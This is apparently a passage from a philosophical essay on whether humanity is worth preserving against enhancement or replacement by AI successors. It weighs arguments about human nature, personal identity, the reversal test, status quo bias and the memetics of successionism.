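Nobody attacks, kills or coerces anyone in *Replace*, so a story that tests our views about loyalty alone should leave those things out too. In one such story, a dying astronaut, the last living human, reaches an empty planet that can support only one new population. Earth and the aliens' planet are both gone. Her ship carries the means to start either a human population or an alien one whose lives would go better, and neither population exists yet. If she chooses the humans, she is not defending herself or preventing a killing, and she has no family left to save. It would be hard to blame her for either choice,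 and choosing the aliens would provoke nothing like the alarm that Alexander's fleet does.

The astronaut story suggests that loyalty alone can make it permissible to prefer a human future, but that loyalty is a much weaker reason than our horror at alien invasions suggests. Successionists can fairly object when people use invasion stories to argue against a voluntary replacement. But they cannot dismiss the remaining preference for humans as a confusion about killing, because the astronaut's choice of the humans still makes sense when no one is killed.

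Williams's comparison with the Basques is more useful here than his example of the aliens. If an old Basque woman's grandchildren all freely choose to speak only Spanish, she has suffered no injustice. She may still be sorry, and may spend her last years teaching Basque to anyone who will learn, without thinking it a better language than Spanish. Someone could feel the same way about humanity. But the woman can tell whether her grandchildren speak Basque, whereas it is far less clear what our descendants would have to keep to remain human.

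## Whether there is a human nature to preserve

People who want humanity to continue need some idea of what has to continue, and many would say it is human nature. Critics doubt that human nature exists, or that it would matter if it did. Hughes (2007), in *Beyond Human Nature*, calls the concept illusory and says it places no ethical constraint on enhancement. *Human Nature and the Transhuman* asks how people who feel obliged to preserve the human essence could know what it is.

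These doubts come from several separate arguments. An argument that defeats one reason for preserving humanity may do no damage to the others.

### Species without essences

In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argues from the way evolution works:

1. Species evolve largely by natural selection, which requires their members to differ from one another.
2. *Homo sapiens* must therefore vary too, so it is very unlikely that any fixed set of traits characterises it.
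3. If all humans do happen to share such a set at the moment, this is largely an evolutionary accident.
4. So anyone who bases ethics on human nature is basing it on "historical happenstance".

Hull thinks that species are historical individuals rather than natural kinds, as Evolving Thoughts' *David Hull's philosophy* explains. Gold is a natural kind because any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it formed. A species is more like a family. A girl who will never speak or reason is human because her parents are. A creature on a distant planet that resembled her exactly would not be human, because it would have no ancestors on Earth.

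Some philosophers still argue that species have essences. Devitt (2023) argues that a species' essence is partly intrinsic, meaning that it depends on what the organisms are like as well as on their ancestry. But Machery (2012) sees a growing consensus that the traditional notion of human nature has failed, so it would be unwise to rest the case for preserving humanity on Devitt's view.

Edouard Machery proposed the best-known replacement for the traditional notion in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008). He accepts that Hull refutes the idea of properties that all humans, and only humans, must have, but defines human nature as the set of properties that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. These include walking on two legs, being startled by unexpected noises and being able to speak. He compares a description of human nature to a field guide to birds, which is still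 accurate when a particular robin has lost a leg. The belief that water is wet is not part of human nature, even though nearly everyone holds it, because people learn it from experience. Shame does have an evolutionary history, since it is probably a modified form of an emotion that the last common ancestors of humans and great apes felt.

On Machery's account, human nature does not determine who is human, other animals can share parts of it, it can change, and there is nothing wrong with lacking it. One might object that this is human nature in name only. He replies that we can still use the notion, as before, to say that humans form a class that matters to biology and that culture alone cannot explain certain traits. This is a good answer for psychologists, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the traits are worth keeping.

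The philosopher Tim Lewens thinks that no respectable notion of human nature could help in debates about enhancement. In his view, biology supports only a very permissive notion, on which human nature is whatever humans are reliably disposed to do, and people are tempted to read more into the term. Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, quote his conclusion that in these debates we are "better off if we refrain from mentioning human nature altogether". Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, agrees with Lewens's criticisms of Machery but not with this conclusion. Ramsey understands human nature in terms of how traits cluster over the course of human lives. This knowledge could warn us about side effects, though we would still have to decide how much they mattered. For example, if a long childhood goes with a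 great capacity to learn, a drug that shortened childhood might make people worse at learning.

Maria Kronfeldner adds a moral worry in *What's Left of Human Nature?* (2018). She divides the traditional idea into three: the descent that makes someone human, the traits that humans typically have, and the inherited resources that help to explain those traits. None of the three is a standard for how people ought to be, yet talk of human nature has often helped people to treat others as less than fully human. One example is the belief that homosexuality is unnatural, which Kaebnick says in *Nature, Human Nature, and Biotechnology* (2024) is still widespread. Someone who wants most people to go on having certain traits should therefore be careful not to imply that people without them are defective.

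Hull's argument defeats any commitment that depends on a property that all humans and only humans have, such as Fukuyama's proposed Factor X, but it leaves a commitment to the human lineage intact and may even support it. Cohen's critics doubted that there was anything beyond the people now alive, called humanity, that anyone could conserve. On Hull's view there is such a thing, which began in Africa and may someday end. The accidental origin of our traits does not show that we should not care about them, just as a couple who met because one of them missed a train do not have less reason to stay together.

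### A mixture of good and bad

Allen Buchanan's objection in *Human nature and enhancement* (2008) applies even if humans have a nature. He first answers the fear that altering or destroying human nature would be bad in itself. He replies that human nature contains both good and bad characteristics, and that we have no reason to think removing some of the bad would endanger the good too much to be permissible. The second fear is that without human nature we could no longer tell what is good, because what is good for us depends on what we are. He replies that we can call parts of our nature bad only because we already judge it by a conception of the good.

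Buchanan, as quoted by Groll and Lott, defines human nature as the characteristics that most mature human beings have, that education and training cannot easily remove, and that help to explain both widespread behaviour and how humans differ from other animals. Some evolutionary biologists think a bias against outsiders is such a characteristic. If we could weaken it, there might be fewer wars, and it would be strange to refuse because the bias was natural. Buchanan compares our nature to a canvas. A painter with only one canvas has to fit her picture within its edges, but if she can get another, she has no reason to keep to the edges of the first.

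Groll and Lott agree that we cannot infer what we should do from the fact that a trait is part of human nature in Buchanan's sense. But they think his definition depends on a second notion of human nature, which they call "human form". To apply the definition, we have to know which human beings are mature, and we cannot learn that from statistics. For example, only a few mayflies out of thousands survive to adulthood. Birds around Chernobyl have smaller brains than other birds, and if the radiation spread over the whole earth, we should conclude that all birds were stunted. So we must already have an idea of how life goes for a creature of a certain kind when nothing interrupts it. Groll and Lott take this idea from the philosopher Michael Thompson. They argue that we can also learn from it what is good for the creature, such as that being held is good for a human baby but not for a salmon.

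A trait can then be very common without belonging to human form. Groll and Lott imagine a heart defect that makes 90% of adults nap at three every afternoon. This trait would meet Buchanan's definition of human nature, but it would still be a defect. They say the same of the bias against outsiders, because calling it a bias implies that there is a correct way to judge people. Human form, unlike Buchanan's human nature, is therefore not a mixture of good and bad.

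This looks too easy, because we can describe the trait neutrally, as a readiness to trust familiar faces more than strange ones. Ancestors who had it may well have lived longer, and a naturalist describing how humans live would have no reason to call it a malfunction. We count it as a defect because we think strangers deserve fair treatment, so, as Buchanan argues in his second reply, we are judging our nature by a standard we did not get from it. Lewens also objects that Aristotelian ideas of this kind have no basis in biological fact.

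Even if Groll and Lott are right, their account gives little reason to preserve human nature, and they think it modestly supports enhancement. A tiger that could run at 150 miles per hour would catch more prey, so the extra speed could be good for it. A deer needs flexible skin, which happens to be easy to pierce, but it would be better off with skin that was both flexible and tough. Likewise, people would be better off without their vulnerability to shingles. Vulnerability to heartbreak may be different, since people cannot love without the openness that lets others hurt them. Groll and Lott conclude that there is some reason not to remove a vulnerability that is inseparable from a good such as love, though other reasons might outweigh it.

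They think, however, that nobody can make sense of a radical enhancement as good for us. Likewise, philosophy cannot be good *for tigers*, because a tiger that could do philosophy would have to be so different that it would no longer be a tiger. This argument is a more careful version of the objection about the clover and the rhododendron, and it counts against Bostrom's case for *Transform*. It doesn't count against Shiller, who never claims that *Replace* would be good for us. The defender of *Continue* also loses an argument, because if it makes no sense to ask whether the change would be good for us, she can't complain that it would be bad for us.

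Buchanan's argument succeeds against someone who defends ageing merely because it is natural, but not against Cohen, who wanted to keep humanity even with some of its faults.

### Humans have always changed

Man Without Qualities' *Cognitive Enhancement* (2012) reproduces an interview from *The Atlantic* in which Buchanan points out that people have already improved their capacities through literacy, numeracy, science and computers. In his view, part of human nature is that people keep trying to improve themselves and are good at it. Human biology has changed too. Most adults once could not digest milk, and the ability spread through some populations only in the last ten thousand years or so.

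A commitment to keep human nature exactly as it is would have failed many times already, and few people would want it to have succeeded. Past changes to human nature are less relevant to the human condition. Learning to read changed what people could do with their lives, but they were still born helpless, depended on others and died. A change that removed birth, dependence and death would be different in kind from anything in the past.

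A critic can answer by dividing the large change into small ones. Imagine a line of people numbered from 0 to 1,000. Number 0 is a woman alive today. Each later person differs from the one before by a thousandth of the distance to a posthuman, with perhaps one more healthy year, a slightly better memory and a childhood shorter by about a week. Number 1,000 was never a child, does not age and can hold a library in her head. The critic then argues:

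1. Number 0 lives a human life.
2. If anyone in the line lives a human life, so does the next person.
3. So number 1,000 lives a human life.

Philosophers call this a *sorites* argument, from the Greek word for a heap. The same reasoning seems to prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, so something must be wrong with it, but philosophers disagree about what. Timothy Williamson holds that there is a sharp line somewhere but that we cannot know where. Others think there are many equally acceptable places to draw the line, all between number 0 and number 1,000. A third view is that truth comes in degrees. If the degree to which people live a human life falls evenly from 1 to 0 along the line, each step of the second premise is 0.999 true. The error in one step is too small to notice, but over a thousand steps the errors add up to the whole distance from 1 to 0.

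On all these views, the two extremes differ, as day and night do despite the gradual change at dusk. So the lack of a sharp boundary is no reason to deny that a posthuman life could be a different kind of life from ours.

The missing boundary does make it hard to decide where to stop. Any rule will be partly arbitrary, like a voting age of eighteen, which excludes a girl the day before her birthday even though she will understand politics no better the day after. We accept such rules because the alternatives are worse. But a person just beyond the limit can always say that she hardly differs from someone within it, and if the limit moves to include her, the next person can say the same.

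A series of small choices can also lead people to an outcome they never wanted. In "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (1990), Warren Quinn imagines a man who wears a device that causes pain. Each week he can turn it up by one setting in exchange for $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He feels no difference between neighbouring settings, so he accepts every time, and eventually he is in so much pain that he would gladly return all the money to be free of it.

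Suppose *Transform* comes about through the thousand small changes, each contributing 0.05 to its total gain of 50. Suppose also that a woman gives the human condition a margin of 60, in Cohen's sense, and that each change takes away an equal share of it, or 0.06. She should refuse the whole series of changes, and she should also refuse the first one. But if she ignores a loss of 0.06 because it is too small to notice, she will accept all thousand changes, gain 50 and lose 60.

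The loss might be uneven. We might lose very little by shortening childhood by a year, but a great deal by shortening it until no child ever needs looking after. She could then accept several hundred steps and stop well before the serious losses, at a somewhat arbitrary point, like the walkers on Davies's beach. Before she starts, she needs a rough idea of which losses she minds.

### Animals, minds and patterns

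People often describe the preservation of humanity as a matter of our survival. Sauchelli argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that whether we would survive a change depends on what we are. He compares two main theories. According to animalism, each of us is a human organism, which lasts as long as its internal organisation stays sufficiently continuous. According to the psychological approach, each of us is a mind or self. Many people think that if surgeons moved their brain into another body, they would go with it, which suggests that they identify with their mind. When machines keep a patient's body working after all thought and feeling have permanently ended, the organism survives without the mind.

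According to some psychological theories, a mind needs a biological brain. Functionalists think mental states depend on what they do and how they are connected, so a suitable computer could have them too. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) treats identity as a pattern of information that different things can carry to different degrees.

These theories differ on uploading a scanned mind to a computer, and on replacing a woman's brain bit by bit with artificial parts that do the same work.

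| What we are | The scan destroys her brain | The scan leaves her brain intact | Artificial parts gradually replace her brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | She dies | She walks out of the clinic, and the copy is someone else | She probably survives while the rest of her body lives |
| Minds that need a biological brain | She dies | She walks out, and the copy is someone else | She ceases to exist at some point |
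| Minds that a computer could have | She may survive in the computer | She cannot be both, and most would say she walks out | She survives |
| Patterns | Her pattern survives | Both carry her pattern, and then they drift apart | She survives as far as her pattern does |

On the animalist view, an organism might survive the slow procedure, since an artificial heart does not end its life and perhaps an artificial brain would not either. Sauchelli describes a nearly opposite case, in which the environment deteriorates so badly that people can live only by replacing their whole bodies except for the upper brain or the nervous system. He thinks animalists would have to say that the organisms no longer existed and that humanity had become extinct, even if the people later went back to biological bodies. Most people who worry about extinction would disagree, so he suggests that a psychological theory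 would suit them better.

Hendrycks expresses the pattern view as an equation. An agent should care about an outcome in proportion to

S = Σ c(i) × w(i)

where w(i) is how well each being i fares and c(i), between 0 and 1, is the share of the agent's own pattern that it carries. When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they divide the credit for it. Suppose the scan leaves the woman's brain intact, and ignore whatever she has in common with other people. She and the copy each count for ½, so if both fare equally well, the total is ½w + ½w = w. If one of them dies at once, the other counts for 1, and the total is still w. After ten years apart, each will have memories that the other lacks, and a death will destroy something that exists nowhere else.

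Hendrycks devised this view mainly for AI systems, which people can copy and merge, though he believes it also fits human beings. It is fairly plausible for an AI system that briefly runs a thousand identical copies of itself. It is harder to accept for the woman, because she may learn on leaving the clinic that she has a day to live, and her copy's good health may not comfort her much.

Derek Parfit discussed a case much like hers in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and thought that having such a copy was about as good as ordinary survival. He argues from another example. A man's body is failing, and surgeons transplant half of his brain into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Both people who wake up remember his life and have his character. If only one half had survived the operation, we would say that he had survived, since people can live with half a brain. But he cannot be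 both people, because they are two and he is one, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. Strictly speaking, then, he no longer exists. Yet it would be absurd for him to dread the second transplant succeeding. Parfit concludes that what matters is psychological connection to someone in the future, by memory, character and intention, rather than identity, and that these connections come in degrees.

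If Parfit is right, people considering *Transform* should worry less about whether the beings at the end would still be them and more about how much of their memory, character and plans those beings would share. This weakens any objection that depends on our ceasing to exist. It also makes continuous survival less reassuring, since Davies's young couple survived their slow change too. In *Replace*, the successors would have few such connections with anyone now alive unless their makers took care to provide them.

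But Parfit's argument is about what a person has reason to want for his own future. It doesn't imply that the people who love him have to accept a copy, just as the husband in Hurka's example didn't have to accept a copy of his wife.

Sauchelli also considers whether artificial successors could be some of us. He imagines that environmental damage turns our descendants into a new species that still speaks some of our languages and enjoys most of our culture. Many people would not call this extinction, so he suggests that "humanity" might cover *Homo sapiens* and any biological organisms properly related to it. A transhumanist who expects to live on in a computer cannot accept this definition, since she thinks one of us could survive without being an organism. And if functionalism is true, conscious machines with the right mental continuity might count as some of us. Sauchelli doubts that present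 AI systems do, because he is not convinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness.

Even if machines could be the same kind of thing as we are, that would not make them members of humanity, so *Replace* might still be the end of humanity. Suppose we are minds, and there are also minds on a distant planet whose inhabitants have never heard of us. They are the same kind of thing as we are, but they are not members of humanity. Membership in humanity, like membership in a family, depends on relations such as descent, upbringing or shared history. Sauchelli's own definition includes a relation of this sort for biological successors, and artificial successors would need one too. A theory of what we are can rule out some candidates, as animalism rules out every machine, but it cannot by itself show that any candidate belongs to humanity.

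Someone who opposes *Replace* because they want *us* to survive has to say what they think we are, but someone who opposes it out of attachment to a long human history can leave that question open. Sauchelli would ask the second person why their connection to that history should matter enough to guide a choice between policies. That question is about the strength of their reason, not metaphysics.

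### Languages, colleges and hedgerows

People preserve many things that have no essence. Few English speakers today can read *Beowulf* without special study, and it would be hard to find a set of words or rules that every form of English has had and no other language has, but nobody concludes that there is no English language to teach. Latin turned into Italian so gradually that no generation of parents spoke Latin to children who answered in Italian, yet the two are different languages. A college can replace all its members and most of its rules and still be the same college. Farmers planted the hedgerows of lowland England and have been cutting and replanting them ever since. People who campaign to save them know that some of the hedges are ugly and that the fields used to look different.

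These examples answer the objections from essence, mixture and change by showing that one can reasonably want to keep something that varies, has faults and has no sharp boundary. Hull's account of species as historical individuals makes the comparison closer, since a language is also a historical individual, held together by people learning it from one another. The question of what we are has a parallel in the question of what a language is. A linguist might say that it is a set of rules, a social practice or something in speakers' heads, and parents can pass it on without deciding which.

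Humanity differs from a language in a few ways, some of which favour preservation. A Basque speaker who learns Spanish can keep her Basque, but someone who becomes posthuman may not be able to keep a human life alongside the new one. People can revive a language from books, as they revived Hebrew for daily use after many centuries. Perhaps artificial successors could revive humanity from stored genomes and records, but they would have to want to, and the first children would have no human parents to raise them. When a language dies, other languages survive and other people can miss it, but there is only one humanity.

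Speakers of a language also correct one another, so they can usually agree on whether a child is speaking it. We have no such practice for deciding who is still living a human life, because we have never needed one. People might develop one as human life changed, but those who had already changed would want a say in it and would probably favor a broad definition.

The most serious difference between preserving ageing and preserving a hedge or a small language is in what people lose. A hedge cannot suffer, and a village that votes to keep its hedges gives up some wheat. Speakers of a small language may miss out on books and jobs, but they can learn another language as well. Ageing kills people, and preserving it requires people to grow old. If a village could vote to keep ageing, it would give up the lives of its own members, including those who voted against.

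## Whether the attachment is only a bias

Defenders of the human condition are often called sentimental, as are people who campaign to save a hedge or a small language. The charge is more serious in their case because preserving ageing means that more people die. The arguments from existing value and from partiality both depend on the claim that people who cherish humanity are responding to something real. If their attachment is only a bias, both arguments lose much of their support.

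### The charge of nostalgia

Suppose a man of seventy wants his childhood village to stay as it was, and his daughter calls this nostalgia. She might mean that he idealises the village, remembering the harvest suppers and forgetting the damp houses and the diphtheria. She might mean that his attachment would fade if he thought calmly about what he wants and what new houses would do for young families. Or she might mean that he loves the village only because he is used to it, and would have loved any other village as much if he had grown up there.

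The charge that someone idealises humanity is fairly easy to check, because it concerns facts. A woman who thinks of human life as love and music can read about famines and dementia wards and see whether she still wants humanity to continue. Cohen's attachment passes this test, since he wanted to keep humanity with at least some of its faults. It is harder to say whether the attachment would survive reflection. Cohen and Williams reflected on it for years and kept it, while Singer and Shiller reflected and gave it little weight.

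The complaint about familiarity is the most troublesome. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words and unfamiliar characters, and they tended to think better of the ones they had seen more often. If we like human life for the same reason, our liking is no evidence of what it is worth.

A feeling with an accidental cause can still fit its object. For example, a woman might be afraid of her neighbour's dog because a different dog bit her when she was four. If the neighbour's dog is dangerous, her fear fits it. Philosophers call an emotion "fitting" when its object has the features to which the emotion is a proper response, such as danger for fear and loss for grief. Being fitting is different from being useful. A widow might be better off with less grief, but her grief is fitting because her husband's death is a loss.

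Attachment to humanity is fitting if humanity is worth preserving, either for its own sake or because of our relation to it. An attachment that comes from familiarity can still be fitting, since people learn the worth of a language or a friend only by spending time with them. But people also grow fond of worthless things this way, so we need some way to tell whether an attachment is fitting other than how strongly people feel it.

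### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a check of this kind. They define status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the status quo, and they suspect that it explains much of the opposition to human enhancement. Their main example is a safe and affordable way to make everyone more intelligent. Critics have feared that cleverer people would be more easily bored, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would then be good to make everyone *less* intelligent. Hardly anyone says yes. They reason as follows:

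1. A critic thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. She thinks that lowering it would too.
3. So she thinks the present level is a "local optimum", better than the levels just above and just below it.
4. Out of all the possible levels, only a few can be local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if ours were one.
5. She should therefore explain why it is one, or why we should stay where we are anyway. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

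The critic might say that evolution has already found the best level of intelligence. This kind of argument works well for the size of the heart relative to the body but poorly for intelligence, because a larger brain once required scarce food and had to fit through the birth canal, and because evolution selects for reproduction rather than happiness. She might instead object to the difficulty of the transition, as someone might who admires the metric system but thinks the United States should not switch to it. Bostrom and Ord reply that school curricula would need rewriting only once, whereas the benefits would last. If she appeals to risk, they ask her to imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans. The tribe could have listed many dangers but could not have foreseen literature or music.

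Some people pass the test. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and our doors and clothes would no longer fit, so it is reasonable to oppose both an increase and a decrease in height. Sandel may pass too, because he seems to think parents should have less influence over their children's traits than they have now.

Kass has more difficulty. The President's Council on Bioethics, which he chaired, worried in its report *Beyond Therapy* that much longer lives might be worth less. It wondered whether people had already gone too far in lengthening life, but said that it would not shorten the average lifespan even if it could, and that the present average was not ideal either. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both a shorter and a longer maximum would be worse, it needs to give an argument. Kass could say that people need enough time to see their grandchildren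 grow up but not so much that they stop taking time seriously. This is the right kind of answer, but it gives no reason to prefer eighty years to a hundred and ten.

### The poisoned water supply

Because drawbacks and risks are hard to weigh by intuition, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In an example with invented numbers, the present level of intelligence is 100.

1. A chemical that nobody can remove gets into the water, and will damage people's brains until the level is 90. A safe gene therapy permanently adds 10. It seems clear that people should take it, which keeps the level at 100.
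2. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, the level will rise to 110.
3. They could stay at 100 by pouring poison into the water themselves, but this would be absurd.
4. So 110 is better than 100, even after allowing for risks and transition costs. It would then also have been good to go from 100 to 110 if nobody's water had ever contained the chemical.

"The status quo" can mean the level people have now or whatever happens if they do nothing, and the example separates the two. Someone attached to 100 for its own sake should want the poison.

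One could object that poisoning people wrongs them, whereas declining to enhance them does not, so the refusal to pour poison doesn't show that 110 is better. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be such a difference but are concerned only with consequences. We can avoid the problem by asking whether anyone should regret the chemical's disappearance. It is hard to see why anyone should, so the example is persuasive for a modest gain in intelligence. It works about as well for healthy lifespan, since few people would take up smoking to keep their lives from getting longer.

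Someone who defends a long childhood can pass the same test that someone who defends the present level of intelligence fails. Suppose a chemical slows children's development, so that they will need looking after until they are 25. A permanent genetic change speeds their development up, and they become independent at 18 as before. Then the chemical disappears, and children will now be capable adults at 11. It would not be absurd to want to undo the genetic change, because many parents would miss the years of looking after their children and could say what they had lost.

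In a note, Bostrom and Ord imagine the poisoning happening repeatedly. Each time, people take the therapy and later recover, until they are far more intelligent than anyone today. Bostrom and Ord ask at which point people should have left the brain damage untreated or prevented the recovery. A defender of *Continue* can judge this series as a whole, like the line of a thousand people leading to a posthuman, instead of judging each step alone.

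The tests also apply only to things that can go up or down by degrees. Much of *Transform* consists of such changes, though Bostrom and Ord concede that the verdict is less definite when a change is very large. *Replace* has no opposite change to consider, because as far as we know all the persons in the world are already human, and the human share cannot rise above 100%. It need not be a coincidence that the best value lies at the end of a scale, since the best share of honestly counted votes is also 100%. Steve Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord believe, and that they overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet its burden of proof.

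### Nebel's reply

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests, and American customers objected until the company brought the old one back. Nebel (2015) opens *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* with this episode and argues that favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He uses "status quo bias" for any tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the tendency is a mistake. A good sign of the bias is that someone would lose the preference on learning that the thing was not the status quo.

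Many economists think that our reasons come from our own preferences, provided that these are informed and consistent. Nebel argues that these economists cannot call the bias irrational, because people often show it when they have all the relevant information. They cannot easily call it arbitrary either. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right at no cost, changing every sign and every driver's habits overnight. Refusing only because people drive on the left now would seem arbitrary, because nothing about driving on the left is worth keeping for its own sake. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from preferences cannot give this explanation.

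Nebel applies Cohen's principle of conserving existing value to the critic who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence. If some things are worth keeping for their own sake, this critic can say that either change would damage something valuable, such as our existing ways of life. She then doesn't have to assume that the present level is best by coincidence. If there is extra reason to keep what exists, the present level will be preferable to slightly higher or lower ones, whatever that level is.

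Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the reasons to raise intelligence may be stronger than the reason to conserve. The critic also has to name something valuable that the change would damage. She could name little if intelligence rose slightly, since most marriages, languages and religions would stay much as they are. She could name far more in *Transform*. Nebel does not think the principle gives us any reason to preserve harm or injustice, because they are bad. Ageing harms most of those who undergo it, so a conservative would have to defend it by pointing to the good things that depend on it.

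*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, objects that Cohen's principle merely turns status quo bias into a theory. This is a real difficulty, because people may find the principle attractive *because* they have the bias, in which case they cannot use the principle to defend the bias. Nebel does not claim to have shown that the principle is true, and warns that people may use it to rationalise. But the reversal test cannot show that the principle is false. Calling the present level a coincidence assumes that a level's value does not depend on whether people already live at it, which Cohen denies.

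### Sour grapes

People also adjust their preferences to what they can get. Nebel discusses Dale Dorsey's example of Erin, who wants above all to be a great dancer. After years of rejection, she becomes a painter and trains herself to prefer painting. Dorsey thinks her new preference does not settle which life is better for her, because it is a case of status quo bias. Nebel allows that she may now have some reason to stay a painter, but agrees that a preference can be good to have without its object being good.

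Praise of mortality could easily be this kind of adjustment. Everyone who has praised death was going to die, and making peace with it was probably good for most of them, but that does not show that mortality was good for them. The suspicion is reasonable, and a defender of Kass has to answer it by showing what mortality contributes. It has much less force against people who want there to be children, friendship and music in the future, because they are not consoling themselves for lacking something else.

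### What psychologists have found

Much of the evidence for status quo bias comes from choices in which there is little to conserve. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser gave some people a plain list of options and told others that one option was already in place. In one task, participants imagined inheriting money and chose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. An option became much more popular when the money was already in it, although moving the money would have cost almost nothing.

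Bostrom and Ord also report a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the more reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

In another experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a large chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord concede that the students may simply have become attached to their presents, which need not be irrational. They add that this does not excuse someone making an ethical judgment, who should not just report what she likes. So their concession helps a woman who claims only that her attachment is no mistake, but not one who claims that *Continue* would be the better outcome for the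 world.

In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall tested whether people think things are good because they exist. They told some participants that a degree required 32 credit hours and that a proposal would change this to 38, and told others the reverse. Participants rated whichever requirement already existed as more "right" and "good". There is nothing precious to conserve in a number of credit hours, so this looks like a bias, although participants may reasonably have assumed that the university had good reasons for its requirement.

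Eidelman and his colleagues then asked whether people rate things more highly the longer they have existed. They told 91 students at the University of Maine that acupuncture was 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 years old, according to Pacific Standard's *Lure of Tradition*, and the students thought better of it the older they believed it to be. Another 29 students, at the University of Arkansas, found an abstract painting more pleasing if they thought it dated from 1905 rather than 2005. University of Arkansas' *Longer is Better?* explains that the researchers wanted to rule out sensible reasons for preferring old things. Acupuncture may have lasted because it works, but a chocolate does not taste better because its brand is old. Participants told that a brand had been on sale for 73 years still rated its taste higher than those told three years, and none of them gave its age as a reason.

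These samples are small, and when researchers recently repeated a large number of social-science studies, only about half of the findings held up. The effect may also not be universal. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) argues that it depends on how much a person resists change. In a reanalysis of earlier data, the Americans who favoured a long-standing practice were those who identified more strongly as Republicans. The chocolate study does not show that everyone who wants humanity to continue is making the same error, but it does suggest that people may not notice when the age of a thing is influencing them.

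*Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, reports four studies of young, healthy people's willingness to take drugs that would improve various mental and social abilities. Participants were much less willing to enhance traits they considered fundamental to the self, such as social comfort, than traits like memory. A general bias towards the present state would have made them equally reluctant about both, so they seem to have been protecting their identity. But their reluctance was not very firm, because they no longer preferred to enhance the less fundamental traits when an advertisement presented a drug as enabling their true self rather than enhancing it.

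Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber studied views about extinction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), with 2,507 participants from Britain and the United States across their studies. They described three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was larger between the first two or the last two. In the main British sample, only about 23% chose the last two, as people who think extinction is uniquely bad would be expected to. The figure rose to about 44% when the victims were zebras, about 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them, and about 77% when survival would lead to an extremely good future.

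The sterilisation result suggests that deaths distract people from the loss of the future, as one would expect from Torres's distinction between Going Extinct and Being Extinct. Most participants showed no automatic devotion to the species, and they cared a good deal about how well the future would go. A successionist might welcome both findings. But nobody offered the participants flourishing artificial successors in place of humans, so we cannot tell from their answers whether such successors would have satisfied them.

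### What a causal story can show

Suppose a man believes that a bridge is safe because a coin landed heads. The coin would have landed the same way if the bridge had been about to collapse, so he has no reason for his belief, though the bridge may be perfectly safe. Philosophers call an argument of this form a debunking argument:

1. People hold a belief because of a certain process.
2. The process would have led them to hold it whether or not it was true.
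3. So the fact that they hold it is no evidence that it is true.

Someone who infers that a belief is false, or that nobody could have a good reason for it, because it stems from a bias commits the genetic fallacy. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* similarly cautions that biases may partly explain why the public opposes enhancement and why some arguments get more attention than they deserve, but that each argument still has to be judged on its merits.

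Natural selection would probably have made us fond of our own kind regardless of its worth. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution can explain away our partiality in this way, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally, because we reach that principle by reasoning. Guy Kahane objects that the principle has no practical implications until we know what is good for anyone, and that evolution also explains why we think pain is bad and pleasure good. If he is right, a successionist who debunks the love of humanity will have trouble staying confident that bliss is good.

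Debunking also weakens beliefs about the world more than it weakens loyalties. If people think human lives are *better* than any artificial life could be, but would have thought the same of any species they belonged to, their opinion is worth little. But a father would have loved a different child if he had had one, and nobody thinks this discredits his love for his daughter. The fact that he raised her explains why he loves her and is also a good reason to love her. If Kahane, Pugh and Savulescu are right that a shared history can justify partiality, then humans' shared history could likewise both explain and justify their attachment to humanity.

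*Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) suggests, against Bostrom and Ord, that the emotional dispositions behind status quo bias probably have some lasting adaptive value. These dispositions may well have helped our ancestors survive, but that does not show that they are wise, since a readiness to plunder neighbours also helped.

### Why successionist ideas might spread

Enthusiasts for change can be biased too. *Biases in bioethics* mentions an "extension bias", the tendency to assume that more of something is better, as in the claim that more intelligence is better than a normal amount. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) gives the most detailed causal account of successionists' views. He treats ideologies as products of cultural evolution, in which people constantly recombine old ideas and the combinations that relieve some mental discomfort tend to spread, whether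 or not they are true.

Kulveit thinks AI causes much of this discomfort. Many people who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Some people are sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, and some have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better and cannot reconcile the new dangers with that. All of them would be relieved to hear that AI's builders are heroes, that history is moving in their direction and that the future will be good. Successionism offers all of this, and it combines ideas that people already had, including disgust at human cruelty, opposition to prejudice and the roboticist Hans Moravec's description of future machines as our "mind children".

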